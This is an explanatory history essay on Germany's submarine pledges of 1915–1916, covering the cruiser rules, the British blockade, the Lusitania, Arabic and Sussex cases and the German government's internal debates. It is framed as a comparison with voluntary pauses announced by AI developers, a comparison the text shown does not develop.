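# The Sussex pledge of 1916, its reversal in 1917, and voluntary pauses by AI developers

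## What was unrestricted submarine warfare, and why did neutrals object?

Unrestricted submarine warfare means sinking merchant ships in a declared zone without warning and without ensuring the safety of those aboard. Germany waged it during the First World War against the Entente, the alliance led by Britain, France and Russia. The campaign began in February 1915 and soon brought Germany into dispute with the United States, the most powerful neutral country. Under American pressure, the German government restricted the campaign later that year, and on 4 May 1916 it promised to apply the older law of the sea to all merchant ships. It withdrew this promise, known as the Sussex pledge, from 1 February 1917, and the United States declared war nine weeks later.

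After Germany's defeat, its new National Assembly appointed a committee that questioned the former leaders and published government files. Gay's *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* collects the committee's findings and memoirs by several of the people involved, so readers can follow the end of the pledge through the accounts of those who took part. This record makes the episode useful to compare with the voluntary pauses announced by AI developers, who, like Germany, can lift the restraints they announce.

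### The cruiser rules

Before 1914, the cruiser rules required a warship's captain to stop and search a merchant ship before he could capture or sink it. He stopped the ship with a signal or a warning shot, then searched it and read its papers to learn who owned it, where it was going and what it carried. He could capture an enemy ship, but he could capture a neutral ship only on particular grounds, above all for carrying contraband, meaning goods of use in war. He was then supposed to put some of his own sailors aboard as a prize crew and send the ship to port, where a court ruled on the capture. He could sink the ship only if he could not bring it in, and he first had to get everyone on board to safety.

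Governments disagreed over parts of this. Britain held that a captor might never sink a neutral ship, while Russia, France, Germany and the United States allowed it in an emergency, according to a survey of the law by the U.S. Naval Institute (1935). The naval powers had tried to settle such points in the *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* (1909), reproduced by the ICRC and usually called the Declaration of London, but it was never ratified. Sinking enemy merchant ships was an old practice, and in the War of 1812 the American navy told its captains to destroy nearly everything they took. Governments agreed that a captor had a duty to the people on board. The American captains of 1812 saved them, and during the Russo-Japanese War a Russian cruiser took everyone off the British steamer *Knight Commander* before burning it.

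German submarines, or U-boats, at first did much the same. On 20 October 1914 U-17 stopped, boarded, searched and then scuttled the British steamer *Glitra*, the first merchant ship sunk by a U-boat, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Woodrow Wilson, World War I, and Freedom of the Seas*. Six days later another U-boat torpedoed the French steamer *Amiral Ganteaume*, which was carrying 2,500 Belgian refugees. The U-boat's captain had mistaken the steamer for an armed cruiser.

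### Why a submarine had trouble obeying

A cruiser had armour and heavy guns, but a submarine had only a thin hull, a light gun at best, and the ability to hide. To stop and search a ship, it had to surface in plain view, where a merchant captain could shell or ram it. Abbatiello (2016), in *Atlantic U-boat Campaign*, adds that the crew was too small to provide a prize crew and the boat had no room for captives. So a U-boat could rarely bring a ship into port or take her people aboard. It could order them into their lifeboats, but whether those were a place of safety depended on the weather and the distance to land. The five main naval powers did not write that test into a treaty until 1930.

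Britain further increased the danger to U-boats on the surface. It mounted deck guns on merchant ships, and even a lightly armed one could outgun an early U-boat, as 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* notes. British ships also flew neutral flags, and the Royal Navy sent out Q-ships, decoys that looked like ordinary steamers but carried hidden guns.

On 19 August 1915, U-27 fired a warning shot from two miles away to halt the British freighter *Nicosian*, which was carrying mules from New Orleans to Liverpool. Most of the freighter's crew abandoned ship. As the submarine closed in, HMS *Baralong*, a tramp steamer serving as a decoy, approached under the American flag. At a hundred yards she lowered that flag, raised the British naval ensign and sank the U-boat. The Admiralty called this a legitimate ruse because the crew had shown their true colours before firing. The sinking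 showed other U-boat captains that a warning shot and a slow approach gave a decoy the chance to attack.

Even so, the German navy treated it as possible for submarines to follow the rules. Its Prize Code of 1916, which the U.S. Naval War College's *International Law Documents* reprints in part, included a procedure adapted for them. The commander could fire a live shell across a ship's bows at once, because nobody can recognise a blank at long range. He could make the ship send its papers over by boat, so that he didn't have to send a boarding party. If the ship was plainly an enemy and he could not bring it in, he could skip the search, signal the crew to leave within a reasonable time, and sink the ship once they had gone. The code also dealt with the problem that some captains, seeing the submarine dive to come closer, had assumed it was letting them go and sailed on.

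According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the seven-month unrestricted campaign of 1915 sank only about half the tonnage that U-boats sank under the cruiser rules between September 1916 and January 1917. Germany had many more U-boats by the later period, so the comparison overstates how effective they were under the rules, but it does show that a submarine could obey the rules and still do great damage.

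Germany and the United States agreed that submarines were badly suited to searching merchant ships, but they drew opposite conclusions. In February 1915, the German government argued that its commanders could not be expected to search ships because doing so would usually expose the submarine to destruction. That May, after a U-boat sank the British liner *Lusitania*, President Woodrow Wilson replied that if submarines could not search ships or take them as prizes, using them against merchant shipping was bound to violate justice and humanity. In July he added that belligerents had a duty to make new circumstances fit the old principles.

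### The British blockade and the claim of retaliation

Germany defended its campaign as an answer to the British blockade. In earlier wars, a blockading fleet stayed close to the enemy's harbours. Mines, submarines and longer-ranged guns had made that too dangerous, so Britain closed the exits of the North Sea instead. The Northern Patrol and the Dover Patrol stopped and searched merchant ships there (Maritime Archaeology Trust, 2021). They also intercepted neutral ships bound for neutral ports in Scandinavia and the Netherlands, from which goods could travel on to Germany.

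This was hard to reconcile with the Declaration of London, under which a blockade could not bar access to neutral ports, and food could be seized only if it was meant for the enemy's forces or government. In August 1914 the United States had asked all the belligerents to follow the Declaration. Germany agreed on condition that its enemies did too. Britain agreed but reserved rights it thought essential to its naval operations, and then put food on its list of absolute contraband, goods that could be seized as war material. On 3 November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area.

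Germany replied on 4 February 1915 by proclaiming the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone. From 18 February, it would destroy every enemy merchant ship there, without always being able to warn those aboard. Neutral ships would enter at their own risk. In a note that James Gerard, the American ambassador in Berlin, cabled home (*File No. 763.72/1481*), the German foreign secretary accused Britain of waging a "war of famine" and said Germany would now resort to famine too. He also offered a bargain, in which Germany would "draw the necessary conclusions" if the Americans could get Britain to observe the Declaration of London and let food and raw materials through. Later that month, Washington proposed a compromise on mines and food to both governments but could not get them both to accept it.

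Germany's claim of retaliation had some basis, since the British blockade did break with the rules as most governments understood them. But the German navy also had military reasons to want the campaign, because its surface raiders were mostly gone by the end of 1914 and its battle fleet was achieving little. Hermann Bauer, who commanded the North Sea U-boats, had proposed a campaign against British trade on 8 October 1914, weeks before Britain's November declaration on the North Sea, and cited British minefields as his grounds. Britain also pointed to earlier wrongs by its enemy. It justified the November declaration by German mines, and when it moved in March 1915 to cut off all German trade, it called that retaliation for the submarines.

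The blockade's effect on German civilians was severe. Herwig, in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, reports that over four years weekly meat consumption fell from 1,050 grams per person to 135, the milk supply halved, and deaths among children under five rose by 50 percent. The German Health Office attributed 730,000 deaths to the blockade. High figures did not come only from Germany, since the British official history put the toll above 750,000, as Cundy (2015) points out. Alan Kramer's entry on the blockade in 1914-1918-online gives a range of 478,500 to 800,000 deaths from hunger-related diseases, but leaves open how many of them the blockade caused. In February 1915 famine was still mostly a prospect. By the "Turnip Winter" of 1916–17, when the potato crop failed on top of the blockade, people in parts of Germany were starving, and the demand to punish England had wide public support.

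### Why lives counted for more than cargo

The United States did protest against the blockade. In a memorandum printed in *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1916, Supplement*, Frank Polk listed objections made from December 1914 to July 1916 over detained cargoes, opened mail and a British blacklist of American firms. In a note of October 1915, the United States called the blockade "ineffective, illegal, and indefensible". It did not threaten war in any of these notes, but it came much closer in its notes to Germany, starting on 10 February 1915, when Wilson warned Berlin of a "critical situation" if the German navy destroyed an American ship or killed American citizens.

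Wilson argued that British and German violations differed in kind. In June 1915 he wrote that England had violated neutral rights and Germany the rights of humanity. He also compared the British to thieves and the Germans to murderers, according to American Foreign Relations' *Freedom of the Seas*. A shipper who lost cargo to the Royal Navy could go before a prize court or press a claim after the war, but a drowned passenger had no such remedy. Wilson used the same reasoning when he asked Congress for war on 2 April 1917. In that speech, which Marine Corps University excerpts, he said that property "can be paid for" but the lives of innocent people cannot.

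The American position was also partial. In 1914 Wilson withdrew a protest against Britain's seizure of food because he wanted to avoid a crisis, and his government made no formal protest when *Baralong* attacked under the American flag. American manufacturers were selling huge quantities of arms to the Entente. Germany complained bitterly about this in its notes, though it had conceded in December 1914 that neutrals were entitled to allow such sales. *The British Blockade*, a wartime pamphlet reproduced on the Lonsdale Battalion site, claimed that the blockade could not kill any innocent civilians, but the mortality figures contradict this. Wilson's distinction holds for neutrals, because torpedoes killed their citizens and the blockade did not, but it is much weaker for the German civilians who went hungry.

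Norway lost more ships than any other neutral. According to figures quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute, German submarines and mines sank 1,716 neutral vessels during the war, of which 929 were Norwegian and only 20 were American. Norway had the larger grievance, but German leaders had more reason to fear American entry into the war.

### The people who decided

Kaiser Wilhelm II made the final decisions on the submarine campaign, and the officials below him competed to influence them. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chancellor since 1909, feared a war with America and resisted the unrestricted campaign until January 1917. Gottlieb von Jagow ran the Foreign Office and signed many of the notes to Washington. Arthur Zimmermann succeeded him in late 1916. Karl Helfferich, first treasury secretary and later vice-chancellor, examined and disputed the navy's statistics.

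In the navy, Grand Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built the battle fleet, told an American reporter in December 1914 that Germany could starve Britain in return. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff led the Admiralty Staff, the navy's planning body, from September 1915. He supported restraint at first but later wrote the memorandum that helped to end it. Reinhard Scheer, who took over the High Seas Fleet in 1916, thought the cruiser rules made commerce raiding too risky for his submarines. The army had a say through the Supreme Army Command. Its chief until August 1916, Erich von Falkenhayn, sided with the chancellor in 1915. His successor, Paul von Hindenburg, was a popular hero after his victory over the Russians at Tannenberg. Hindenburg's deputy, Erich Ludendorff, held the real power in Gay's view.

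As German ambassador in Washington, Count Johann Heinrich von Bernstorff had to deliver Berlin's messages. Wilson drafted important protests himself. Robert Lansing, his Secretary of State from June 1915, increasingly favoured joining the Entente. Edward House, a close adviser known as "Colonel", dealt with both sides in Europe as Wilson's personal representative.

The Arabic pledge of 1915 covered passenger liners, and the Sussex pledge of 1916 covered all merchant ships. The dates below for the notes and pledges of 1915 and 1916 follow the Office of the Historian's document list for the 1916 *Papers*. Herwig and the German parliamentary committee date the decisive conference at Pless, in Silesia, to 9 January 1917, while the Naval History and Heritage Command dates it to 8 January.

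| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February 1915 | Germany declares a war zone around Britain and Ireland |
| 18 February 1915 | The first unrestricted campaign begins |
| 7 May 1915 | U-20 sinks the *Lusitania* |
| 19 August 1915 | U-24 sinks the *Arabic* |
| 1 September 1915 | Germany gives the Arabic pledge |
| 24 March 1916 | UB-29 torpedoes the *Sussex* |
| 18 April 1916 | The United States threatens to break off relations |
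| 4 May 1916 | Germany gives the Sussex pledge |
| 8 May 1916 | The United States replies to the pledge |
| 22 December 1916 | Holtzendorff sends his memorandum to Hindenburg |
| 9 January 1917 | The Kaiser decides at Pless to resume the unrestricted campaign |
| 31 January 1917 | Bernstorff notifies Lansing |
| 1 February 1917 | Unrestricted submarine warfare resumes |
| 3 February 1917 | The United States breaks off relations |
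| 6 April 1917 | The United States declares war on Germany |

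## What did Germany give up in 1915, and why did the dispute return?

In 1915 Germany promised to stop sinking passenger liners without warning, and it withdrew its submarines from the Channel and Britain's west coast. It made no promise about freighters. The dispute returned in February 1916, when Germany announced that it would no longer warn armed merchant ships before attacking them. By then its navy had many more submarines.

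Helfferich, who was still treasury secretary at the time, later described the arguments inside the government in a memoir that Gay reprints in English. He had opposed unrestricted submarine warfare and wrote after Germany had lost the war, so he had good reason to show that he had been right. The diplomatic papers confirm most of his dates, but he is the only source for the private conversations he reports.

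### The first campaign

The Kaiser and Bethmann Hollweg hesitated before they approved the declaration of 4 February 1915. Helfferich recalls a dinner in November 1914 at which a senior naval officer remarked that the British liner *Oceanic* had almost hit a German mine. The Kaiser thanked God that it had not. "We do not wage war against women and children," he told the officers, whatever the other side did. According to Helfferich, the Kaiser and Bethmann Hollweg could agree to the submarine campaign only because the submarines had orders to spare neutral ships. Supporters of the navy later complained that Bethmann Hollweg had slipped this restriction in afterwards and ruined the campaign. Helfferich answers that the memorandum Germany sent to other governments on 4 February already contained the restriction, and the text supports him on this point.

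The navy had few submarines and hoped to frighten ships away more than to sink them. The Foreign Office expected little trouble from the United States. Zimmermann, then its under-secretary, had sounded out Ambassador Gerard and concluded that Washington would only protest on paper. This proved to be a mistake when Wilson, in his note of 10 February, promised to hold Germany to a "strict accountability" (quoted in GG Archives' *The Sinking of the Lusitania and WW1*).

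On 28 February Germany accepted most of the American compromise on food and mines. It offered to limit its submarines to stopping and searching merchant ships if British ships stopped flying neutral flags and food could reach German civilians, though it also asked for raw materials. Britain refused on 13 March, saying Germany had not fully accepted the terms on mines.

By then neutral ships were already among the victims. On the second day of the campaign, according to *The Battle of the Atlantic*, U-8 torpedoed the tanker *Belridge*, a neutral ship sailing between neutral ports. The first American to die was Leon Thrasher, who drowned on 28 March in the sinking of the British steamer *Falaba*. A month later a German aeroplane attacked the American ship *Cushing*, and on 1 May a submarine torpedoed the American tanker *Gulflight*, and at least two Americans died. The American government listed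 all these cases in its first note on the *Lusitania*, which Austin Community College reproduces, because it wanted Germany to answer for the whole method and not for a single captain's error.

### The *Lusitania* and a secret order

U-20 torpedoed the *Lusitania* off Ireland on 7 May, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them American, according to 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Prize Law*. The German embassy had warned in American newspapers against sailing on British ships, and the liner was carrying war material, but neither fact calmed American opinion. Wilson's government demanded that Germany condemn the sinking, pay for the damage and prevent another.

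The two governments then argued for more than two months. Germany maintained that a few American passengers could not make an enemy ship immune from attack. It offered safe passage to American passenger steamers if their owners marked them clearly and announced their sailings in advance. Washington refused because accepting special arrangements for some ships would have meant giving up Americans' general right to travel. In its third note, in late July, it warned that it would regard another such sinking as "deliberately unfriendly", a phrase that in diplomacy came close to a threat of war. It also invited Germany to work with it to defend the freedom of the seas against any violator, which could only mean Britain.

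Meanwhile the German government had already partly given way. After the *Lusitania* it secretly ordered submarine commanders to spare liners. It told neither the Americans nor Bernstorff, who spent the summer trying to persuade Washington of Germany's good intentions without knowing the best evidence for them. A public order would have admitted to the German navy and press that American protests had worked, which the government was unwilling to do. Because the order was secret, Germany accepted the military disadvantage of restraint without getting diplomatic credit for it.

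On 5 August Helfferich proposed that Germany accept Wilson's invitation and order its submarines to follow American principles for the time being, provided that Washington took immediate steps to make Britain obey the Declaration of London. If Britain had not changed its methods within a reasonable time, Germany would be free to act again. His reasons were partly financial. American banks had so far lent the Entente limited sums, but he expected the United States to put its full financial power behind Germany's enemies if it entered the war. He also worried about the Balkans, where the fate of Turkey was in doubt. The Foreign Office did not support the plan, and the head of the Admiralty Staff, Gustav Bachmann, fought it. Helfferich says the Kaiser was coming round to it when the next sinking took that option away.

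### The *Arabic* pledge

On 19 August U-24 was about to sink a British steamer south of Ireland when the liner *Arabic* came into view. The submarine's commander later reported that the liner had turned towards him and he thought its crew meant to ram him. He dived and torpedoed the liner without warning, killing 44 people, three of them American. The *Arabic*'s surviving officers swore that they had not intended to ram the submarine.

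The German government now had to choose between the navy's freedom of action and relations with Washington. *september 1st 1915* (2015) traces its decision to a conference at Pless on 26 August. Tirpitz lost the argument there, and Bethmann Hollweg had instructions sent to Bernstorff, which Berlin meant him to pass on in confidence. Lansing told Bernstorff that a private assurance was worthless because only a public one could calm American opinion. Bernstorff then released the key sentence on his own initiative on 1 September, and his superiors reprimanded him.

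Bernstorff wrote in a letter that liners "will not be sunk by our submarines without warning" or without "safety of the lives of non-combatants". The promise applied only "provided that the liners do not try to escape or offer resistance". An American newspaper printed the letter under the headline *Kaiser Yields to All the Demands of United States*.

That headline was wrong, mainly because the Americans had asked for warnings to every merchant ship and Germany had offered them only to liners. In *The Ambassador in Germany (Gerard) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram that reached Washington on 31 August, Gerard had told Lansing that he expected an offer on passenger liners but did not believe Germany would stop attacking freight ships. Most of the ships that supplied Britain were freighters, so the German navy kept the targets that mattered most to it. Freighter crews, and any Americans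 who sailed with them, had no more protection than before. In mid-September Bernstorff urged Berlin, without success, to extend the warnings to freighters. He argued that freighters were slow and easy to warn, and that surprise was valuable mainly against fast liners, which Germany had just agreed to warn.

The word "liner" was also unclear. The Americans took it to mean any steamer that ran on a regular route, while the German navy meant only large passenger ships in scheduled service. The Spectator's *11 September 1915* (1915) repeated the word with the aside "whatever that may mean diplomatically". Under either definition, a commander looking through a periscope could not always tell whether a ship was a liner. The exception for ships that tried to escape or resist gave him even more discretion, because he alone judged what the other ship was doing. The commander of U-24 had claimed that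 the *Arabic* threatened his submarine, so Germany could have used the exception to defend the sinking that led to the pledge.

Later accounts sometimes overstate the promise. The 1914-1918-online entry on the Sussex pledge dates the Arabic pledge to 18 September and describes it as giving civilians thirty minutes to leave any ship. Bernstorff's letter is dated 1 September, and he made no such promise for freighters.

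The pledge was first tested three days later, on 4 September, when a submarine sank the liner *Hesperian* without warning (Sass, 2015, *Germany Backs Down, As Spy Scandals Erupt*). Soon afterwards the German government sent Gerard a memorandum defending the commander who had sunk the *Arabic* and refusing to accept any duty to pay compensation. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Germany (Gerard)*, Lansing called the pledge Bernstorff's "personal note" and wrote that his department was "impatiently awaiting" the full orders to the submarine commanders. Bernstorff warned Berlin that the Americans had begun to suspect that Germany gave way in principle and evaded the obligation in practice.

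Germany gave way again on 5 October. Bernstorff told Lansing that the commander had broken his orders by attacking the *Arabic*, that the German government regretted and disapproved of the attack, and that it would pay for the American lives lost. Bernstorff again chose the word "disapproved" himself, although his instructions did not clearly allow it, and the navy resented it. The United States accepted this as a settlement, according to the Office of the Historian's *The German note of October 5, 1915*. The settlement left the *Lusitania* case open.

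Germany did not announce its most important concession. Hurd (1924), in *The Merchant Navy*, the British official history, quotes an order to submarine commanders to "cease from any form of submarine war" on Britain's west coast and in the Channel, where American passengers were most likely to be. In the North Sea the submarines now worked under the cruiser rules. The navy shifted its effort to the Mediterranean, where sinkings went on much as before. Hurd attributes the difference to the smaller chance of harming Americans there. But at the end of December a submarine torpedoed the British liner *Persia* in the Mediterranean without warning, killing 334 people. Hurd calls the attack a breach of the pledge to the United States.

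### American pressure or too few submarines?

Germany may have retreated because it feared war with the United States, or because it had too few submarines to win the campaign.

The numbers give the second explanation some support. Germany began with about thirty operational boats, and some were always in port or on the way to their stations. The 1914-1918-online entry *Submarines and Prize Law* puts the early rate of sinkings at about two ships a day. *The Battle of the Atlantic* counts only 29 ships, of 89,517 tons, in the first month, which is closer to one a day. Either rate was small compared with the traffic in and out of British ports. The historian Paul Halpern, cited by 1914-1918-online, found that the merchant tonnage lost from the start of the war to September 1915 roughly equalled the tonnage that shipyards built. Britain was therefore not running out of ships. Helfferich wrote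 that the results fell far short of what the navy had promised, and he used this to argue for a deal.

Germany curtailed the campaign while it was becoming more effective. Submarines sank about 185,800 tons in August 1915, more than twice the figure for the first month and more than British yards could replace in a month. If a lack of boats had forced the retreat, it is hard to see why the navy would have retreated at its most successful point, or why its leaders would have fought the decision. Tirpitz offered his resignation over it in early September, which the Kaiser refused, and Bachmann lost his post to Holtzendorff. Germany's choice of which waters to leave also points to American pressure. A navy that was simply short of boats would have sent the ones it had to the western approaches to Britain, where they could sink the most ships, but Germany sent them to a sea with fewer Americans.

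American pressure therefore explains when and how Germany retreated, but the concession also seemed bearable because Germany was short of submarines. Bethmann Hollweg could tell the Kaiser that Germany was giving up a weapon not yet proven capable of winning the war. That argument would weaken as Germany steadily built more submarines.

### How armed ships lost their protection

Several reasons for restraint had weakened by the end of 1915. The navy expected to have more than fifty submarines by the spring. Bulgaria had joined Germany's side and Serbia had collapsed, so the danger in the Balkans that had worried Helfferich in August was mostly over. Holtzendorff's Admiralty Staff now claimed that an unrestricted campaign would defeat Britain within six months. Falkenhayn, who had backed the chancellor in 1915, had changed his mind. According to Hurd, he told the Kaiser early in the new year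 that the army could not force a decision without the navy's help.

Lansing then gave the Germans a useful argument. On 18 January 1916 he proposed to the Entente governments that submarines follow the cruiser rules in return for merchant ships carrying no guns. He reasoned that even a light gun was a weapon of attack against a submarine. He added that his government was seriously considering whether to treat armed merchant ships as auxiliary cruisers, which are merchant ships taken into naval service. An enemy can lawfully sink an auxiliary cruiser on sight.

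Germany adopted this reasoning before the Entente had replied. In a memorandum that Helfferich dates to 8 February, and that Washington had by 10 February, it announced that it would soon treat armed enemy merchant ships as warships. It relied on British instructions found on captured vessels, which it read as telling armed merchant captains to attack submarines and not merely to defend themselves. The German foreign secretary called the ships "merely auxiliary war cruisers" in a statement preserved by the Office of the Historian. The new orders took effect at the end of February. German officials called this "intensified" submarine warfare to distinguish it from unrestricted submarine warfare.

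Helfferich thought this was a mistake. No one had consulted him, and he heard of it only when a naval officer announced it to the press. His main objection was that a commander often could not see through a periscope whether a steamer carried a gun, so he was bound to make mistakes, and each one could restart the quarrel with America. Helfferich also suspected that when the admirals said "intensified" they meant "unrestricted". He would have preferred to settle the *Lusitania* case first. Lansing had reopened it in January and was demanding that Germany admit the sinking had been illegal. Bethmann Hollweg's government refused because it feared that admitting this would permanently rule out a harsher campaign.

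On 28 February the German government explained how the new policy fit with its promises of 1915. It said that the pledges of 1 September and 5 October did not apply to armed ships, and insisted that it had not changed them. The statement is listed in the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1916*. One American newspaper reported it under the reassuring headline *Unarmed Ships Safe from Attack*.

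Germany had some basis for this reading. It had promised to warn liners only if they did not resist, and it could argue that a crew with a gun and orders to use it had already decided to resist. But nobody had mentioned guns in September. The original wording made a liner's protection depend on what her crew did when a submarine met her, whereas under the new reading an armed liner lost it before she left port. As Britain armed more of its merchant ships, the pledge covered fewer of them, even though its wording stayed the same.

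Wilson rejected the German position. In a letter to Senator William Stone on 24 February, he wrote that it plainly contradicted Germany's recent assurances, and he refused to let Americans lose the right to travel on armed ships. Some members of Congress wanted to warn Americans against sailing on such ships, or even to forbid it. On 3 March the Senate voted 68 to 14 to set the proposal aside. Britain turned down Lansing's bargain on 23 March. Two days later the American government issued a different rule from the one Lansing had floated in January. At sea, a submarine commander had to presume that a merchant ship carried its gun for defence, unless he had conclusive evidence of intent to attack. Helfferich never understood the change and called the January proposal a "strange interlude". The Germans had some cause for complaint, since they had taken their argument from the American Secretary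 of State. But Lansing had offered the Entente a bargain that required concessions from both sides, and Germany had claimed the concession it wanted without waiting for an agreement.

### Tirpitz's fall

The navy saw the intensified campaign as only a step. Its planners had drawn up a long statistical study of the British economy to back their six-month forecast, and they collected supporting opinions from businessmen and bankers. Helfferich says that the planners chose these experts carefully, yet many still added reservations. He also complains that the navy could promote its case in the press while its critics could not reply without revealing military secrets.

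Bethmann Hollweg asked Helfferich to check the study. Helfferich looked at Britain's stocks, the shipping still available to it and the excellent harvests in the countries that supplied it. He concluded that even if the submarines sank as much as the navy promised, Germany could not count on defeating Britain in the foreseeable future. He also considered war with the United States much more dangerous than the navy did.

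The Kaiser heard the arguments at headquarters in the first half of March 1916 and sided with the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, against a fully unrestricted campaign. At Bethmann Hollweg's request, he also transferred the navy's press department from Tirpitz to the Admiralty Staff to stop the agitation. Tirpitz, who had tried to resign twice in 1915, resigned again, and this time the Kaiser accepted. His successor, Eduard von Capelle, agreed with the chancellor about submarines. At the end of the month, the budget committee of the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed a compromise calling for the effective use of submarines and respect for the legitimate interests of neutral countries. Even the parties that wanted an unrestricted campaign did not formally ask for one.

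The chancellor had removed his strongest opponent but left the intensified campaign in place. Helfferich describes a campaign against armed enemy ships, while 1914-1918-online describes an unrestricted campaign that spared only passenger liners. If the second account is right, commanders could again attack unarmed freighters without warning, which was more freedom than Berlin had admitted to Washington. The navy had 52 operational submarines when the campaign began on 1 March. They sank 143 ships in two months, and Germany lost four submarines. On 24 March, a German submarine torpedoed the *Sussex*, an unarmed Channel steamer with Americans on board.

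## What did Germany promise in May 1916, and on what condition?

On 4 May 1916 Germany promised that its submarines would warn every merchant ship, including freighters, and save the people aboard before sinking it. Germany also reserved the right to reconsider if the United States could not make Britain obey the law of the sea. The United States accepted the promise but rejected this condition, and Germany did not reply. The two governments therefore never agreed on whether the promise was conditional, which mattered a great deal when Germany withdrew it in 1917.

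### The attack on the *Sussex*

The *Sussex*, a French steamer, left Folkestone for Dieppe on 24 March with at least 325 passengers. A torpedo hit her without warning at about 2:50 p.m. She normally carried only passengers and was not on the route that troopships used, according to the American note of protest in The Commoner's *The Submarine Issue* (1916). She stayed afloat and reached Boulogne under tow with many people still on board. A witness named Marshall, quoted in The Spectator, saw a crowd rush one of the lifeboats and throw babies into it. The boat capsized after it got clear of the ship, and rescuers saved only a few of the people in it. Another survivor, Edna Hilton, testified in a deposition that there were only four lifeboats and that hers had three holes in it. *S.S. Sussex March 1916* includes her deposition and lists some of the dead, among them the Spanish composer Enrique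 Granados and his wife.

The American note counted about 80 passengers killed or injured. Later accounts often misreport this as 80 deaths, as Helfferich does in the memoir that Gay reprints. The 1914-1918-online entry puts the dead at fifty. It also says the ship was sunk, but then reports that the French navy repaired her at Le Havre and sold her to Greece after the war. Lansing at first believed the attack had killed some Americans, but when Germany offered compensation in May, the newspapers mentioned only injured Americans.

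The commander of UB-29 reported torpedoing a British minelayer of the new *Arabis* class, and on 10 April the German government denied that one of its submarines had hit the *Sussex*. Lansing had predicted such a denial, with a British mine as the excuse, in a letter written soon after the attack (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to President Wilson*). But the time and place of the commander's attack matched those of the *Sussex* explosion, and American officers established that the torpedo was German-made. Gerard cabled from Berlin on 22 April that the German government seemed surprised by the strength of the proof.

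### The ultimatum

Lansing told Wilson that "the time for writing notes discussing the subject has passed". He wanted to send Bernstorff home and break off relations unless Germany admitted that submarine warfare was illegal in general, paid for the American casualties and guaranteed a change of method. He knew Germany might respond by declaring war, and that the timing was awkward because of trouble with Mexico and a treaty then before the Danish government.

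Wilson waited more than three weeks and then asked for less, without demanding a confession. In his note of 18 April, he treated the attack on the *Sussex* as part of a deliberate practice, so punishing one officer would not settle the matter. He warned that the United States would sever diplomatic relations unless Germany immediately abandoned its "present methods of submarine warfare against passenger and freight-carrying vessels". The Arabic pledge had not covered freight-carrying vessels.

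In the note, Wilson repeated his 1915 objection to any use of submarines against commerce, which would have ruled out even a campaign that followed the cruiser rules. But he demanded only that Germany give up its present methods, so it could go on sinking merchant ships after warning them. He told Congress the substance of the ultimatum the next day, and after that he could no longer drop the threat quietly. In *President Wilson's Speech to Congress Regarding Unrestricted U-Boat Warfare, 19 April 1916*, he said he had reached the decision "with the keenest regret" and asked for Congress's support.

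### America or Verdun

Bethmann Hollweg hurried back to Berlin from headquarters, and the government met over Easter, on 23 and 24 April. Of the two leading admirals, Holtzendorff opposed a return to the cruiser rules, while Capelle, Tirpitz's successor, said the rules would not badly reduce sinkings, because surfaced submarines were already sinking most of their victims with gunfire. He expected that share to rise as submarines grew larger and carried heavier guns. Helfferich recalls that Capelle's assessment made an almost unavoidable decision easier.

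The ministers also wanted something in return. Helfferich revived his idea from the previous August of linking a German concession to Wilson's offer to work for the freedom of the seas. The ministers debated whether to make American action against Britain a formal condition or merely to say that Germany expected it. They chose to state only an expectation because the Spanish ambassador had given them a friendly warning that Washington would treat a conditional concession as insufficient, break off relations and go to war.

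Gerard gives the American side of the same argument in *My Four Years in Germany*. The Kaiser invited him to headquarters at Charleville, in occupied France, where he dined with the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, nearly every day. Bethmann Hollweg repeatedly tried to make the settlement depend on American action against Britain, but Gerard refused. On 1 May the Kaiser asked him why the United States had not broken the British blockade. Gerard answered that if one man stepped on his flower beds and another killed his sister, he would probably go after the murderer first.

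Meanwhile Falkenhayn nearly upset the plan. Eight days earlier he had agreed that Germany must avoid a conflict with America, but now he told the Kaiser that he would have to abandon the attack on Verdun, the French fortress where his army had been fighting since February, if the navy restrained its submarines. He argued that success there would not be worth the losses if Britain got a breathing space and France could hope for more British help. "So you have the choice between America and Verdun!" the Kaiser told Bethmann Hollweg on 30 April. Helfferich heard this from the chancellor, who telephoned and asked him to come at once. By the time Helfferich arrived the next afternoon, Holtzendorff had given way to the chancellor's political arguments and the Kaiser had decided against a break with America.

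The dispute had been about how dangerous America was and how much the submarines could achieve. Nobody in Helfferich's account argued that the sinkings were wrong. Bethmann Hollweg had also begun to see a use for the concession, because he hoped Wilson would try to mediate a peace once the quarrel with America was over.

### The note of 4 May

*Germany's Response to U.S. Ultimatum Regarding Unrestricted U-Boat Warfare, 4 May 1916* reproduces the German reply, which consists mostly of complaints. Jagow conceded only that the ship torpedoed on 24 March might have been the *Sussex*. He rejected the charge of indiscriminate destruction and repeated Germany's objections to the blockade and American arms sales. He then announced a new order to the navy that merchant ships "shall not be sunk without warning and without saving human lives", inside or outside the war zone, unless they tried to escape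 or resisted.

Lansing (1916) compared this order with the earlier ones in a memorandum for Wilson. If, as Jagow said, the navy had already been following the cruiser rules except towards enemy freighters in the war zone around Britain, the new order helped only those freighters. Lansing could not see why Jagow called this a concession to neutrals. The American complaints had mostly concerned passenger ships, which the old orders already protected on paper. If German commanders read the new order as loosely as they had read the old ones, nothing would change. He told Wilson that the reply had "all the elements of the 'gold brick' swindle", a confidence trick in which the victim buys a gilded brick as solid gold.

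He was right to distrust the old orders, but he undervalued the new one. Americans also worked on British freighters, so the order protected neutrals too. The single rule was easier to follow because a commander no longer had to decide whether his target was a liner.

The exception for ships that fled or resisted was ordinary law, but it left the status of armed ships open. On 3 May Gerard heard that the draft excluded them from protection. He immediately told the Spanish ambassador and other colleagues that this would mean a break in relations, hoping that word would reach the German Foreign Office. The final text contained no such exclusion. Lansing inferred from the words about resistance that the order covered armed ships, since a ship could resist only if it had the means. Jagow did not say so, and he did not withdraw the February memorandum on armed ships.

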